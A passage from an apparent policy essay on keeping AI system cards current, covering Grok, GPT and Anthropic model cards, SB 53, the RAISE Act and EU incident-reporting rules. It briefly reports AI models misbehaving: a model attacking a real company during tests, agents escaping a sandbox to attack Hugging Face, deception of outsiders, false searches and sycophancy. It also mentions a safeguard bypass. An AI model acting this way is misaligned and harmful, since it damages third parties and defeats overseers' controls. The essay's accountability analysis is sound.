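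xAI has begun to do the same. On August 17, 2026, five days after it published its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, it corrected the results of four evaluations, including those for self-harm and dishonesty. The changelog names the tests but gives neither the old scores nor the reason for the change, so readers who relied on the first version can't tell from the entry how wrong it was.

A developer can also update a card when the product changes. On June 11, two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the card's passages about the model's hidden limits because it had decided to make those limits visible. The revised card described the new behavior correctly, but Anthropic had overwritten the original description, so readers must look elsewhere to learn exactly what critics had objected to.

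### What readers of the original report would still believe

The GPT-5.1 card gives no indication of the false searches or the high rate of deception that OpenAI reported a month later. The GPT-4o card is similarly incomplete, though this matters less now that OpenAI has withdrawn the model from its consumer app.

The Grok 4 card includes a score for political bias but does not mention that Grok had praised Hitler on X. Readers may also put too much trust in the prompts that xAI publishes. In the card, xAI presents these as a way for the public to see the instructions Grok receives, but the published prompts had not included the instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts.

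In its announcement of Opus 4.7, Anthropic quoted its own assessment that the model was "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". A customer who read no further would not know that the model had attacked a real company during testing. The assessment might still accurately describe ordinary use, but readers should be able to weigh the evidence themselves.

The Fable 5 card still contains its original claim about how hard the cyber safeguards are to break. That claim remains defensible, but the card omits the suspension and the new classifier. It also omits Anthropic's later decision to relax the rule at the center of the dispute. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, the main activity that Amazon's technique had unlocked in Fable 5.

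Anthropic's rating of alignment risk, the danger of catastrophic harm from a model's own misaligned behavior, shows how reports can drift apart:

1. On June 9 the summary of the Fable 5 card gave the risk as "low", although a later section gave it as "very low".
2. On June 25 Anthropic changed the summary to "very low".
3. On July 24, the day it identified the first three break-ins, Anthropic repeated "very low" for Fable 5 in the Opus 5 card.
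4. In August it raised the rating for its models to "low" in its Risk Report, a periodic review of all of them.
5. On September 1 it used "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The Fable 5 card still has the rating from step 2. Anthropic has a reason not to treat this as an error. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thinks its arguments probably still support "very low" and raised the rating because it had become less certain. But a reader comparing the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cards could easily mistake Anthropic's lower confidence for evidence that the newer model is more dangerous. A one-line note in the older card would prevent this.

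### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must state, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

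SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each company largely sets its own threshold. The law has no general requirement to amend a report when someone later finds a fault in an unchanged model.

Developers must separately notify the state of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

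- Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorization, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
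- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law, but the New York law gives developers much less time to notify the state.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They must also keep their technical documentation up to date and show it to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it.

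The EU's code of practice comes closest to a duty to correct. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories prepare a Model Report for the AI Office and must update it if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Further post-training, new tools, and serious incidents or near misses can be grounds for an update. Each update includes a changelog. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so it can correct a Model Report without changing the public system card.

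| Rules | Deadline for notice of an incident | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
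| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California exempts these notices from its public records law. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined information, so readers may not be able to connect an incident with a particular system card.

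Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it has a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting the Californian and European rules. It publishes a system card with each release, where it discusses how the new model changes its latest Risk Report. This keeps the overall assessment fairly current, but older cards stay as they were.

### Three events under these rules

The GPT-4o update and Grok's posts happened before any of these rules applied, so the question is what would happen under the rules today.

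The GPT-4o update is the only one of the three that might require a new public report in California. OpenAI retrained the model, but it considered the update subtle and could argue that the change was not a substantial modification. It has not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4o, so it is also unclear whether the model would count as a frontier model. Even if it did, OpenAI could publish the required summary of catastrophic risks without mentioning flattery. The update would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident. In the EU, OpenAI would have to notify the AI Office if it linked the update to a death or serious harm to someone's mental health. Flattery without such harm would probably not require any action.

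The two American laws would probably require neither a correction nor a notice for Grok's posts. xAI blamed a change in the instructions around the model, and hateful posts don't fit any of California's four categories. European law is less clear. If the posts breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, xAI would have 15 days to send a confidential notice of a serious incident under the code, whose safety chapter it has signed. Someone would first have to establish which obligation the posts breached and whether the model caused the breach.

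The case for a confidential notice is strongest for the intrusions during tests, at least in Europe. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24, 2026, so if they were serious cybersecurity breaches under the code, the five-day deadline was July 29. In its July 30 post, Anthropic said it had contacted Irregular, the affected organizations and the team that runs the software repository. It did not mention a regulator, though a confidential notice need not appear in a public post. The legal position is uncertain because the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and several hundred rows of exposed data may not amount to serious harm. The intrusions also look like the kind of incident or near miss that should prompt an update to the Model Report.

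California's definition fits Anthropic's cases poorly. No injuries were reported, and Mythos 5 used its malicious package to deceive outsiders rather than Anthropic. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closer to meeting the definition because the agents escaped an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. This arguably subverted the developer's controls, but the law also requires deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the attack met both conditions, OpenAI had until August 4 to notify the state, 15 days after it traced the attack to its own agents.

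None of the three events would clearly oblige a developer to correct its published system card. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It is unclear whether a developer breaks this rule by leaving a statement online after learning that it is wrong. California's 15-day period begins at discovery, so it may never begin for a developer that doesn't search its records. Anthropic had not searched its own before July.

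### The case for and against continuous updates

The main argument for updating a report for as long as its model is in use is that people keep consulting the report. A company choosing a model in October will probably read that model's card, and is unlikely to search the developer's blog or a successor's card for warnings. By then the developer already knows about the problem, and telling readers takes much less work than finding it did. The revisions to the Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 cards show that developers can change a card within days when they want to.

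The time required is a serious objection to running new tests after every update. Suppose a developer changes a product 60 times a year and a full set of evaluations takes ten working days. Testing every change would take 600 working days a year, while testing only the five changes most likely to affect safety would take 50. Anthropic already makes a similar choice for new models. It may skip trials with human participants when a model does not advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the assessment.

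Cost is a strong objection to continuous retesting but a weak one to adding dated notes, because a correction often needs no tests. For example, Anthropic could have added two sentences to the Opus 4.7 card with the date of the disclosure and a link to its July post.

Frequent small changes could make a card harder to use, even if each takes little work. Researchers who cite a score need to know that it will still be there next month, and readers could miss an important warning among dozens of entries about prompts and servers. A developer can avoid the first problem by keeping every version available and adding notes without overwriting the original text. It can avoid the second by setting a threshold for which changes to include. The European test, whether new information materially undermines the case for accepting a risk, is a sensible start, but it would leave out faults such as sycophancy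 or false searches unless the developer also applied it to the ordinary claims in its cards.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A developer that publishes a working jailbreak before it has a fix puts users at risk. But most of the problems in these five reports were not secret techniques. Even for the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic explained what the method had achieved and how the company had responded without publishing the prompts. A card could include the same description after the fix, and the Californian and European rules both allow developers to withhold details for security reasons.

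Developers might write vaguer reports if they knew they would have to correct them publicly, and lawyers may advise against publishing a correction that a plaintiff could quote. Both pressures already apply to postmortems, which developers publish anyway.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial alternative. They appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. In the August 2026 report, the company revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after finding that a gap in its classifiers had lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have made this correction. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was skeptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it did not have to reveal. He adds that this depends on the company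 not silently omitting the worst of it.

A periodic report is better than a system card for risks that involve several models or the company's own security. It is less useful to someone with a question about one model, and a problem found just after publication may not be reported until the next edition, months later. Anthropic also has a Transparency Hub, a website dated October 2, 2026, with short summaries of its models' system cards. A list of known problems for each model, with dates and links, would fit there, but the original card would need to link to it.
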